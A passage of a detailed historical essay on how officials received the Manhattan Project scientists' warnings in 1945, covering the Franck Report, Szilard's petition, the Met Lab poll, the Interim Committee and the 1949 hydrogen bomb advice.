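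The remaining hope was to stay ahead by building more and better bombs. The committee thought this would give little safety, because a country with fewer bombs could still strike first, and might be tempted to if it feared being outnumbered. It could hide bombs in American cities in advance and set them off together. Retaliation would be difficult if the attacker's people and factories were spread over a large territory.

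The committee supported this with some arithmetic. The 20-kilogram bomb that it forecast would split 6 per cent of its material and destroy about 3 square miles of a city. (Splitting that share would release about 22,000 tons, so the forecast of 20,000 was consistent.) The committee then estimated that 10 tons of material could destroy 500 square miles or more. That was cautious, since ten tons would make about 500 such bombs, enough for some 1,500 square miles. A hundred well-chosen blocks of 5 square miles held enough of the country's people and industry for their loss to be "a staggering blow". The only defence would be to break up the big cities and move people and factories across the country, which a dictatorship could do more easily than the United States. (The committee gave the country's area as six million square miles, about twice the real figure, but nothing depends on it.)

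In hindsight, this is the weakest step because the committee did not foresee weapons that could survive a surprise attack, such as submarine missiles, which both superpowers later relied on to deter each other. But such weapons were many years away in 1945, and even with them the superpowers could only retaliate against an attack, not block it.

If none of these methods would work, safety depended on an international agreement. Franck and his colleagues thought one was possible because the Russians too would dread losing Moscow and Leningrad. They saw a lack of trust as the obstacle, so how the world first learned of the bomb mattered a great deal. If the United States secretly built an indiscriminate weapon and suddenly dropped it on a city, other countries would hardly believe that it wanted to abolish such weapons. Franck and his colleagues recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives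 of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

The Franck Report did not rule out using the atomic bomb on Japan. After a demonstration, the United States could do so if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps following an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate a certain area. The scientists also doubted that the first few bombs would break Japan's will, since ordinary bombing had already burnt most of its large cities. They answered the argument that taxpayers would demand a return on their money by pointing out that the country had large stocks of poison gas, yet polls showed the public did not want to use it, even to shorten the war.

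#### The argument for pessimists

The committee then addressed readers who thought international control was hopeless. It argued that if an arms race was inevitable, it would begin in earnest as soon as the United States revealed the bomb, so the United States should delay revealing it. The project had so far relied on slow and expensive methods to make its material. It was about to learn how to convert thorium and common uranium into bomb material on a large scale, which would provide "a really substantial stockpile" in five or six years. Until then, the United States should leave other countries guessing whether a bomb was possible.

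The Franck Report is cleverer than its reputation as a moral appeal suggests, because it advised against a surprise attack on Japan whether or not an official believed in international control. The rest of its advice depended on that belief. Officials who were optimistic about control should demonstrate the bomb soon, and those who were pessimistic should not demonstrate it at all. Franck and colleagues admitted that delay had drawbacks. The public might not pay for research on a weapon it had never heard of, enough information might leak to start the arms race anyway, and other nations might grow suspicious.

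The argument for delay also fits poorly with the committee's opening claim that secrecy would soon fail. Stalin already knew about the project through his spies, so American silence would have kept less from him than the committee supposed. But the Soviet government did put far more effort into its own bomb after Hiroshima than before, as the committee had predicted.

The Franck Report was most definite that an international agreement on nuclear weapons would need controls: "No paper agreement can be sufficient." It suggested rationing uranium ore, with resident inspectors at the mines, though this would rule out nuclear power. The alternative was to allow unlimited production and account for every pound of uranium, which would require more trust. The report called these ideas preliminary and left the details to statesmen and lawyers.

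### From Chicago to Stimson's office

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, hoping to give it to Stimson in person. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so Franck left the report with an assistant. The aide's motive is unclear, but the lie may have been a routine way to protect Stimson's time, since he was seventy-seven and very busy.

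Compton attached a covering note urging Stimson to study the report. He complained that it did not mention "the probable net saving of many lives" if the bomb ended the war. This was not quite fair, since the committee had written that the loss of trust might outweigh the saving of American lives. But the committee had not estimated how many lives were at stake, and could hardly have done so without access to the plans for invading Japan. Compton also objected that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next. The committee meant its proposed demonstration to give that warning, though Compton could reasonably doubt that an explosion in a desert would do so as effectively as using the bomb in the war.

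On 1 June, ten days before the date on the report, the Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb without warning. On 16 June its four scientific advisers recommended direct military use in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), and the committee repeated its recommendation on 21 June. Compton, who had passed the scientists' case to officials with a covering note criticising it, was one of the four advisers, so he also helped to judge it.

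Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report, but he did receive a summary of its basic arguments. The surviving one is a memorandum that his assistant George Harrison sent him on 26 June, five days after the committee Stimson chaired had settled the matter for the second time. Burr describes Harrison as "reminding" Stimson of the scientists' objections, which suggests that Stimson had heard them before, so he probably knew roughly what the Chicago scientists wanted.

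### What the censors changed

In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the Franck Report. Congress was debating whether civilians or soldiers should control atomic energy, and an officer who passed on the request guessed that the scientists wanted to show they had seen the problems before the bombs fell. The Army agreed in February but required eight changes, which Wellerstein (2012) traces in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*.

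Some of the censors' changes protected real secrets. They took out mentions of thorium, probably because Groves was quietly buying up the world's supply. They reduced "a million times more destructive" than a rocket bomb to "a thousand", perhaps because a million hinted at the hydrogen bomb. Other changes are hard to explain as security measures. The censors removed a sentence about the "fateful importance" of how the world first learned of the bomb, and another warning that a surprise attack might destroy the chance of agreement. They also replaced a remark that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone" with a politer version.

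They covered one sentence so heavily with ink and typed x's that it was unreadable on microfilm. Wellerstein examined an original in 2014 and made out that the scientists had feared early use "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany". He is unsure only of the word "nascent".

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed the censored text in May 1946. The printed version also lacked the passage about a large stockpile in five or six years, although the Army's list mentions only the word "thorium" from that passage, and Wellerstein could not tell who cut the rest. Readers therefore got a weaker version of the argument for pessimists. Some copies still circulating come from the edited text. The versions also differ on the area that a single future bomb might destroy, which is more than five square miles in the original summary and more than ten in the published one.

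### Which warnings reached a decision maker

| Document | Main claim | Channel | Highest known recipient | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr's letter, 22 May 1944 | Competition and control need thought | Sent to Churchill after their meeting | Churchill | No known reply |
| Bohr's memorandum, 3 July 1944 | Agree on control before the bomb is ready | Frankfurter | Roosevelt | A friendly talk, then rejection and enquiries into Bohr |
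| Bush and Conant, 30 Sept 1944 | The monopoly will be short; share science and inspect | Direct to Stimson, who had accepted the offer of a draft | Stimson | Never went to Roosevelt; Stimson later took similar ideas to Truman |
| Jeffries report, 18 Nov 1944 | Plan for nuclear research and regulate weapons | Within the Met Lab | Compton | No known effect on policy |
| Szilard's memorandum, March 1945 | Weigh the long-range effects of using the bomb | Einstein's letter, then Truman's staff | Byrnes | Byrnes disagreed |
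| Bohr's memorandum, 24 March 1945 | Open science and inspection, before it is too late | Bush, after Roosevelt's death | Stimson | Unclear whether he read it |
| Franck Report, 11 June 1945 | No surprise attack on Japan | Franck and Compton | Stimson, in summary | The Scientific Panel disagreed |

Access to powerful people was not enough for scientists to persuade them. Bohr reached the highest officials and fared worst. Roosevelt and Churchill each heard him in person, and within weeks of the second meeting they had ordered enquiries into his conduct. Szilard got an hour with a powerful man and seems to have annoyed him.

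Bush and Conant did better, but their case differed from the others in several ways. They already advised Stimson, who knew how Bush had learned of the project. He had invited the paper, they kept it short, and they did not ask him to decide anything that week. Franck's committee wanted officials to reverse a recommendation they had just made, with the first test five weeks away. There are too few cases to tell which difference mattered most. I suspect it was the invitation, but the table can't prove that, and Bush himself noted that foreign policy was not his job.

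### Shut out, or heard and overruled

Rabinowitch remembered feeling that the Chicago scientists "were surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall". They could write to Washington or go there and talk to somebody, but they never got a reaction. Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, likewise holds that the government ignored their advice, and that heeding it might have prevented the bombings. By contrast, the arms control analyst Michael Krepon (2011) writes that Stimson and his advisers, including Oppenheimer, found the Franck Report's recommendations unpersuasive.

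Good evidence supports Krepon's view. The Scientific Panel responded within days, and Stimson had been telling Truman since April that the monopoly would not last. Officials also accepted one proposal that many of the scientists shared, to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it. Truman did so at Potsdam on 24 July, but in a casual remark that did not mention control. Even Ralph Bard, an insider as under secretary of the Navy, could not change the plan. His memorandum proposing a preliminary warning to Japan reached Stimson on 28 June.

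Burr cites the historian Martin Sherwin, who observed that Franck's committee and Truman's advisers both expected an atomic attack to shock the Russians. The committee thought the shock would destroy trust, while Byrnes in particular thought it would make the Russians easier to deal with. More access would not have settled that disagreement, because neither side could prove its forecast in June 1945.

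Nobody sent the Chicago scientists a reply they could answer, so it is too generous to say that the officials outargued them. The scientists never got to respond to Compton's point about lives, or to learn what the government knew about Japan's willingness to surrender. Stimson accepted their premise that the monopoly would be short, but there is no sign that he worked through their argument that even a pessimist should wait.

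After the war, Stimson accepted part of Bohr's case. At Potsdam he had advised Truman to go slowly and consider using the monopoly on the bomb to change the Soviet state. By 11 September 1945, when he wrote *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945), he had concluded that this would not work, and he urged a direct approach to Moscow about controlling the bomb. Bohr had proposed the same approach more than a year earlier, before the bomb was built.

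## The petition and the poll of July 1945

By the end of June 1945 the Chicago scientists had heard nothing back about the Franck Report, and Szilard wrote a short petition to Truman that argued on moral grounds instead. He tried to collect as many signatures as he could. In July the Met Lab's management also polled its scientists on how to use the bomb, and 150 of them voted. The petition and the poll come closer than any other sources to a count of opinion inside the project before Hiroshima.

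Szilard did not expect to change the decision, but he thought the scientists should go on record. He recalled concluding that a test was near when the Army suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos.

### How the wording changed

In the first draft, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, dated 3 July, Szilard (1945) called atomic bombs a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities". He wrote that American aircraft were already bombing Japanese cities by methods that Americans had condemned a few years earlier, when the Germans used them on England. He asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". This request was not quite consistent with what he had allowed a few paragraphs earlier, that the country might have to re-examine its position if Japan refused publicly announced terms.

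The next day he sent copies to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In the covering letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945), he explained that he had left out arguments from expediency because they would need a full analysis of America's position after the war. He wrote that many of his colleagues blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, although protest could have cost them their lives, while the scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors. He underestimated his own risk, since Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell the same day looking for evidence against him. Szilard added that the public knew nothing of the choice, so the project's staff were the only "sample of the population" able to form an opinion.

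Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed the first draft. Others objected to the wording, and Szilard rewrote it to broaden support. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, he dropped the passages on ruthlessness and on the bombing of England. He added a warning that if rival powers held such weapons without any control, every city would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation", and argued that America's lead brought an "obligation of restraint".

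He also changed the request, which now asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the Allies had published their surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing the terms, had refused to surrender. If that happened, it asked Truman to make the decision himself and weigh the moral responsibilities involved. The signers now accepted that the country might "find itself forced" to use the bomb. Although the final version was softer, it had only eleven more Chicago signatures than the first.

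The government arguably met the petition's literal condition, although Truman had not read the petition. The Allies published surrender terms at Potsdam on 26 July, and Japan had not accepted them by 6 August. The terms would hardly have satisfied Szilard, because they did not mention the emperor's future. Burr reproduces a note of 29 June in which John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, called this the most contentious point. McCloy wrote that the people who knew Japan best thought the country was very unlikely to accept terms without a promise to keep the emperor.

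The final text of Szilard's petition contains no request for a demonstration, though people often remember one. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes him saying in 1960 that a demonstration was not "the real issue". Threatening violence to force a sudden end to the war seemed to him as immoral as using it, and he believed negotiation would have made both unnecessary.

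### Who signed

Szilard and 69 others at the Met Lab signed the final version, though some counts are 67 or 68. At least twelve of them worked in biology or health, and eleven had "junior" in their job titles. Senior signers included Wigner and Walter Bartky, an assistant director who had gone with Szilard to see Byrnes. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and James Nickson, a medical doctor, signed. The other five had already given Stimson their views, so their absence is only weak evidence that they disagreed.

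Wigner took a copy to Oak Ridge, where at least 67 people signed a different text. They asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb's power, and to give Japan time to consider the consequences of refusing to surrender, before using the weapon "without restriction". Unlike Szilard, they also argued on practical grounds, writing that this course would make the bomb more effective in the current war.

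One of the signers, the microbiologist Howard Gest, could not find a reliable account of what had happened to the petition, so decades later he went through the file at the National Archives. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counted 18 signatures on a version dated 13 July, 67 on the Chicago version and 67 on the Oak Ridge version, 152 in all. The journalist Peter Wyden had given 88 for Oak Ridge. Wyden also reported that the Army stopped the petition from circulating there, and that a colonel reprimanded Wigner because the text hinted that the bomb was almost ready. If so, the Oak Ridge total depended on when the Army stepped in as well as on how many people agreed.

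Nichols complained that Szilard had set off "other petitions" and claimed that the papers as a whole generally supported the plans for using the bomb. Some of the papers may have been counter-petitions supporting its use, but Gest describes none and found that all the versions he counted had essentially the same message.

Nobody collected signatures at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had long discouraged political talk. Szilard had written to Teller, who consulted Oppenheimer, and Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate the petition. Wyden called this a ruling by Oppenheimer, but Gest found only persuasion. Teller later said he regretted taking the advice, though the historian Martin Sherwin saw evidence that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer all along. The lack of signatures is therefore little evidence of what the rest of the staff thought. The Nuclear Museum quotes Lilli Hornig, a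 chemist at Los Alamos, who heard about the petition and "thought that was a good idea", but believed the military had made its decision well before.

### From Szilard to Stimson's office

Szilard's colleagues pressed him to send the petition through official channels, and he reluctantly agreed.

- 19 July: Szilard gives the petition to Compton.
- 25 July: Nichols sends it to Groves with a covering letter.
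- 1 August: Groves's office delivers it to Stimson's office.
- 6 August: The United States bombs Hiroshima.

Groves held the papers for about a week, although they only had to cross Washington. Nichols had recommended sending them on to Truman "with the proper comments". He thought this would help keep scientists with political ideas within "proper channels".

Stimson's staff made the final decision not to forward the petition. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, gave the reasons in a May 1946 memorandum for the files. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the use of the bomb and that the scientists had had "adequate opportunity" to express their views through the Scientific Panel. Truman was also out of the country. Harrison put the papers in the secret file.

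The last reason is weak, since Harrison had cabled news of the Trinity test to Stimson at Potsdam within a day. The second is only slightly stronger, because the panel had reported that scientists disagreed and then sided against the people who later signed the petition. Arneson also described the petition as urging that the bomb "not be used in the present war". Gest calls this a blatant distortion, and the wording is certainly much closer to Szilard's first draft than to the final text.

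Gest is inconsistent about whether Stimson was back in Washington by 1 August. He found no later comment on the petition by Stimson or Truman. Szilard had asked that only the person authorised to open the president's mail open his envelope. Gest found the envelope in the file, roughly torn open and with no official receipt mark.

The petition might not have changed anything even if it had reached Truman. He later told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided that it would not be enough. This is a postwar recollection, and it does not address the petition's request, which concerned surrender terms.

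After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition, and Groves had it classified secret. An officer told him that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project that might have slowed the work. The Army released the petition in 1958. The same file holds two undated lists, probably from late 1945 and late 1946, that grade the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and often give the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the lists' details with the text of Szilard's petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. He may be right, but the grades and dates alone don't show that anyone lost a job for signing.

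### The ballot at the Met Lab

Farrington Daniels, who ran the Chicago laboratory under Compton, organised the poll in response to a letter from Compton. *Unexpected Opposition* instead attributes the poll to Groves, who may have prompted it. Daniels (1945) describes the procedure in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*. He took the questions by hand to eight section chiefs and asked them to show the sheet to "some of the members" of their groups, one person at a time. Each voter put the number of the option closest to their view in an envelope. Daniels then collected and destroyed all the question sheets. He did not poll the Argonne Laboratory or the Patent Division, and about two thirds of the remaining academic staff voted.

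| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
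| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The first three options allowed military use in the end and received 23 + 69 + 39 = 131 votes, or 87 per cent. Options 2 to 4 involved some kind of demonstration before full use or instead of it and received 69 + 39 + 16 = 124 votes, or 83 per cent. Both totals include the 108 people who chose option 2 or 3.

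People have quoted whichever total suited them. In his letter to Groves, Nichols cited the 15 and 46 per cent as support for the existing plans, and in a 1987 book he added them to say that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan "in a military setting". *U.S. News and World Report* added options 2 and 3 in 1960 and reported that 72 per cent wanted a demonstration and a new chance to surrender. *Unexpected Opposition* calls the 87 per cent figure a manipulation. The figure is arithmetically correct, but it is misleading without the fact that 108 of those 131 people wanted something else to happen first.

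Voters could have taken "a military demonstration in Japan" to mean exploding a bomb over an empty area or dropping one on a naval base. On the loosest reading, it could even describe Hiroshima, if Japan then had a chance to surrender before more bombs fell. The contrast with the "experimental" demonstration in option 3 suggests a real military target, but "before full use" suggests something well short of destroying a city. Nobody appears to have asked the 69 people who chose it what they meant, so the share willing to see the first bomb hit a target with people in it could be anywhere from 15 to 61 per cent.

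Nichols was still wrong to count them as supporters of the plan. The Interim Committee wanted to use the bomb at the earliest opportunity, without warning, on a war plant or military installation surrounded by homes. Anyone who wanted the most effective military use could have chosen option 1, and only 23 people did.

### Before or after Trinity

A common transcription of the memorandum from Daniels dates the vote "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday, so either the weekday or the number is wrong. Ptak (2008), a bookseller who writes about the history of science, places the poll in July but before the Trinity test. If the weekday is also right, the vote was on 5 or 12 July, and a copyist could easily have misread 12 as 18. The vote almost certainly took place on Thursday 12 July, four days before the test.

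The voters therefore did not know whether the bomb would work. Anyone who chose a demonstration in front of Japanese observers had to accept that it might fail. The voters probably also had a smaller weapon in mind, since Franck's committee had predicted that a 20,000-ton bomb was ten years away. News of Trinity could have moved opinion either way, by making a demonstration look safer or the bomb more decisive. The earlier date also means the poll results existed for twenty days before they reached Stimson's office.

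### Names, ballots and missing information

Four months after Groves said he had heard no rumours of anyone flinching, about 150 people at two sites had signed a request for restraint. The Army controlled their jobs and clearances, and signing identified them, so the number of signatures probably understates agreement. In Chicago, 70 people signed, but 124 chose an option with a demonstration when they could vote by number. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the petition and the ballot offered different things.

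The ballot protected voters better than the petition protected signers, but the section chiefs decided who saw it. Even if everyone who did not vote would have chosen option 1, about half or more of the eligible staff would still have preferred an option with a demonstration. If the 150 voters were two thirds of the eligible staff, about 75 people did not vote, and the share would be 55 per cent. With Ptak's figure of about 250 eligible staff, it would be almost exactly half.

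Neither source shows what the scientists would have thought had they known what officials knew. On 12 July, probably the day of the vote, American intelligence circulated a decoded cable about the emperor's decision to seek Soviet help in ending the war. Burr also reproduces a summary from 17 July, the date on the petition, of a cable in which the Japanese foreign minister rejected unconditional surrender. Both cables were directly relevant to Szilard's request that the Allies publish their terms. The Chicago staff saw neither. They also could not vote for his main condition, because none of the five options mentioned surrender terms.

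## Committee minutes and hearings: how officials treated the advice, 1945 to 1954

The officials advising Truman had settled how to use the bomb before the Met Lab polled its staff. The Truman Library's *The Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb* lists notes of eight Interim Committee meetings between 9 May and 19 July 1945, all but one held before the likely date of the poll. Lieutenant Gordon Arneson, the committee's secretary, wrote summaries instead of transcripts, so the notes are good evidence of what the committee concluded but much weaker evidence of why.

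Stimson chaired the committee. In a study for the U.S. Army (1957), the historian Louis Morton lists the other members as Stimson's assistant Harrison, Byrnes (representing Truman), Bard of the Navy, William Clayton of the State Department, Bush, Conant, and the physicist Karl Compton, brother of the Met Lab's director. None of them was an expert on Japan.

### The meetings of 31 May, 1 June and 21 June

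The committee met the Scientific Panel on the morning of 31 May, with Marshall and Groves present. Stimson opened by calling the project "a new relationship of man to the universe" and saying that, without control, it might become "a Frankenstein which would eat us up" (Malloy 2009, *Four Days in May*). The group spent most of the morning discussing the post-war world, including what to tell the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer recalled in 1954 that Stimson had wanted to know whether the bomb offered any hope of "less barbarous relations with the Russians".

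Burr notes that the agenda also included "undesirable scientists". Groves complained about people whose discretion and loyalty he doubted, and the committee agreed not to get rid of them until the bomb had been used, or at least tested. Szilard had visited Byrnes three days before the meeting.

The idea of a demonstration came up over lunch. According to F. G. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb*, a Department of Energy history, Lawrence suggested it and the others objected. The bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and an attack after the demonstration would have lost its shock value. Lawrence remembered Oppenheimer and Groves saying that the only worthwhile demonstration was an attack on "a real target of built-up structures". The conversation lasted an hour at most, since lunch ran from 1:15 to 2:15.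 Marshall, who two days earlier had suggested using the bomb first on a purely military target such as a naval base, left at lunchtime and missed the afternoon.

In the afternoon, after "much discussion" of targets, the details of which Arneson did not record, Stimson concluded that the United States would give no warning and would not concentrate on a civilian area, but would try to impress as many inhabitants as possible. The others generally agreed. Conant suggested a vital war plant that employed many workers and was closely surrounded by their houses, and Stimson accepted. The historian Barton Bernstein calls this an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, which seems fair, since an atomic bomb could not destroy such a plant and spare the houses.

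On 1 June the committee heard from executives of four companies that had worked on the project. They strengthened its belief that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind in building the plants. Byrnes then proposed that the committee formally recommend using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and the members agreed.

The committee repeated the advice on 21 June, after the Scientific Panel had reported. The wording now specified that the target should be a military installation or war plant near homes or other buildings "most susceptible to damage" (Teaching American History, *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*). The committee also wanted to revoke a wartime agreement that gave Britain a veto over using the bomb on other countries. Britain consented to the attack on 4 July. The minutes of the Combined Policy Committee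 (1945), a joint body that included the American and British governments, record Field Marshal Wilson giving that consent in one sentence.

### The Scientific Panel's two pages

Stimson's office asked the panel to comment on the first use of the weapon. The two-page *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), dated 16 June, first recommended telling Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, that the weapon might soon be ready, and inviting their suggestions on how to cooperate. Gosling reports that the committee instead advised Truman only to mention at Potsdam that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon.

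The panel then reported that its colleagues disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them now would weaken America's position in later negotiations. Others wanted to use the bomb immediately to save American lives, and cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The panel's four physicists sided with the second group. They wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel's account simplified the case made by Franck's committee, which had not ruled out using the bomb after a demonstration.

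In the last paragraph, the panel said that scientists had thought about these problems longer than most citizens but had no special competence in solving political, social or military ones. This is an odd disclaimer to find straight after a military recommendation. Physicists could estimate how bright a demonstration would be and from how far away people would see it, but they could not use physics to predict whether it would persuade the Japanese government to surrender, and the panel had no intelligence about Japan. "We didn't know beans about the military situation," Oppenheimer said in 1954. He added that they did not know whether Japan might surrender for other reasons or whether an invasion was inevitable.

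The disclaimer may have been an honest attempt to tell Stimson how much weight to give the answer. If so, it failed, since Arneson later cited the panel as evidence that the scientists had had an adequate opportunity to be heard, and the panel's verdict became a standard part of the official defence of the bombing.

Morton writes that Stimson referred the Chicago petition and poll to the panel before it reported, but both date from July, after its report. This mistake makes the consultation look broader than it was.

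### Bard's dissent

Bard joined the unanimous recommendation of 1 June, but less than four weeks later, in *Memorandum by Ralph A. Bard, Undersecretary of the Navy* (Bard, 1945), he asked for a warning. He wrote that he had felt this way ever since he had been in touch with the programme. If he remembered correctly, he already had doubts when the committee's notes recorded its recommendation as unanimous.

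Bard proposed warning Japan two or three days before using the bomb. He suggested that American emissaries meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the China coast after the Potsdam conference to explain Russia's position, tell them something about atomic power, and pass on whatever assurances Truman wished to give about the emperor. Bard thought the Japanese government might be looking for such an opportunity. He wrote that nobody in the country could usefully estimate the plan's chances and that "the only way to find out is to try it out."

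The panel was equally uncertain about Japan but drew the opposite conclusion. It rejected a demonstration because it could not think of one likely to work, while Bard thought a small chance was worth taking because he saw nothing in particular to lose. They disagreed mostly about how much harm a failed attempt would do. Stimson later argued that nothing would have done more damage than a warning or demonstration followed by a dud. Morton points out that only two bombs would be ready by August, and that even a successful test on the ground could not prove that a bomb dropped from an aircraft would explode. These risks were real, but they weighed more against a public demonstration than against a private conversation in China, which could have been vague about the weapon.

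It is not certain that anyone discussed the memorandum with Truman. Burr reports that the historian Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard met Truman, who said he had already examined the question of a warning. But Bard later denied that they had met, and the White House appointment logs support his denial.

### Stimson's diary and the missing conversations

Stimson's diary fills some of the gaps in Arneson's notes. On 28 May he resolved to make the bomb his main occupation. The next day he met Marshall, Navy Secretary James Forrestal and Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, to discuss easing the demand for unconditional surrender. Grew, a former ambassador to Japan, wanted to promise that the emperor could stay. Stimson agreed in principle but said the time was wrong. He called it "an awkward meeting" in his diary because some of those present did not know about the bomb, which "would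 govern the whole situation".

Malloy thinks this postponement mattered a great deal. Stimson expected to return to the terms once the bomb was nearly ready, but over the next few days the committee decided how to use the weapon without discussing what Japan would have to accept. By 24 July Stimson was urging Truman to reassure the Japanese about their dynasty, according to a diary entry quoted with the Potsdam papers (Stimson, 1945). The proclamation issued two days later did not include that reassurance.

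On 30 May Stimson demanded to see the target list. Groves tried to put him off, saying he wanted to show it to Marshall first. According to Groves's later account, Stimson replied, "On this matter I am the kingpin." He and Marshall turned down all three proposed cities that morning, Kyoto in particular. Yet the following afternoon Stimson accepted a target surrounded by houses, and the notes do not record why. Malloy's suggested reasons include the money already spent, the fire-bombing of Tokyo in March, and a Los Alamos design best suited to wrecking light buildings. On 6 June Stimson told Truman he did not want the United States to get a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities". In the same conversation he worried that the Air Force might leave Japan so thoroughly bombed that the new weapon would not have "a fair background to show its strength".

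He may also have misunderstood what he had approved. On 28 May the Target Committee, a group of officers and Los Alamos scientists, had decided to aim for the centre of the chosen city and disregard the industrial areas, which were small and mostly on the outskirts. Malloy finds no sign that Groves, who knew this, corrected Stimson or Conant when they talked about a war plant as the target. Aircrews later chose aiming points for their effect on the whole city. Anyone relying only on the Interim Committee's notes would therefore be wrong about the target.

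The minutes of a White House meeting on 18 June, where Truman reviewed the plans to invade Japan, have a similar gap. They cover casualties, weather and airfields at length but refer to the atomic bomb only as "certain other matters". McCloy recalled that when he raised it there was "a sense of shock even among that select group". He also said he had proposed keeping the emperor and, if that failed, telling Japan about the bomb. But according to Marshall's biographer Forrest Pogue, McCloy opened the subject by asking, "Why not use the bomb?" The minutes don't show which account is right.

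Secrecy explains some of these omissions. Habit probably explains others, because Arneson recorded routine business in detail. In his notes of the 19 July debate on a draft atomic energy law (Interim Committee, 1945), he named Groves as the person who wanted an inventory to follow the fiscal year instead of the calendar year. At the same meeting, three days after the Trinity test, Bush and Conant submitted a paper on international control through the United Nations. The members deferred it until after Potsdam. Arneson described the paper and then gave the matter two sentences.

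### Whether there was a decision to influence

Historians disagree about whether advice could have changed anything. Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that Truman made "a real decision", choosing among various kinds of diplomacy and warfare. Bernstein thinks Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as "a decision not to override previous plans". Malloy finds no evidence that any senior official, under Roosevelt or Truman, considered whether to use the bomb, though officials did argue about how, where and when to use it.

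The officials' statements mostly support Bernstein. Stimson wrote in 1947 that he had never heard a responsible member of the government suggest holding the bomb back, and Oppenheimer testified that "we always assumed if they were needed, they would be used". Both men had a reason to present the bombing as inevitable. Truman signed no order. General Thomas Handy, the acting chief of staff, issued the bombing order on 25 July with Stimson's approval. Under it, the Air Force was to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, so Nagasaki required no new decision.

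Alperovitz can reply that Truman had other options. Grew was pressing for a promise about the emperor. On 18 June Marshall read out a paper by the Joint Chiefs, who thought that Russia's entry into the war might well be "the decisive action levering them into capitulation", either at once or shortly after a landing in Japan. Putting off a promise while continuing an attack is a choice, even if nobody calls it one. But officials considered these options in separate meetings. The invasion planners hardly mentioned the bomb, and the Interim Committee did not discuss surrender terms. In a diary note of 17 June (Truman Library, 1945), Truman weighed whether to invade Japan or to bomb and blockade it, which he called his hardest decision so far.

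Norris's description fits this evidence best. It suggests that persuading Truman not to use the bomb at all would have meant overturning an assumption everyone around him shared, but that advisers might have changed the target, the warning or the terms, which were open to argument in late May. Stimson got Kyoto removed from the target list over Groves's objections, and OSTI notes that Nagasaki took its place. The Chicago scientists' report reached Stimson's office two weeks after those discussions. Even prompt advice might have failed, since Marshall's proposal for a military target was dropped one afternoon while he was out of the room.

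### The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949

The panel became much more willing to give political advice after Hiroshima. The committee had asked the four physicists only about the future of research. In *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), dated 17 August, they told Stimson that the prospects for a "super bomb" were quite favourable, but doubted that better weapons could do much to prevent war. They could not promise that the United States would have a lasting lead, or that a lead would keep it safe, and they unanimously urged international arrangements to make future wars impossible.

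Four years later, some of the same people could say this as official advisers. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over from the Army in 1947, had a General Advisory Committee of nine scientists and engineers. Oppenheimer chaired it, and its members included Conant, Fermi and Rabi. After the Soviet test of August 1949, Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, urged his colleagues to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Teller and Lawrence made the same case to officials and members of Congress. The AEC asked the advisory committee for its opinion, and the committee met from 28 to 30 October.

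All eight members present advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden and had written beforehand that he regretfully could not conclude that the country should hold back. The committee still supported other nuclear weapons, and the first part of its report called for more production of bomb material and for work on battlefield weapons. The committee judged that an "imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" of the hydrogen bomb had a better than even chance of success within five years, though only a full test could show whether a given design worked.

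Its objection was to the size of the weapon. The area that a blast destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the yield:

area ratio = (yield ratio)^(2/3)

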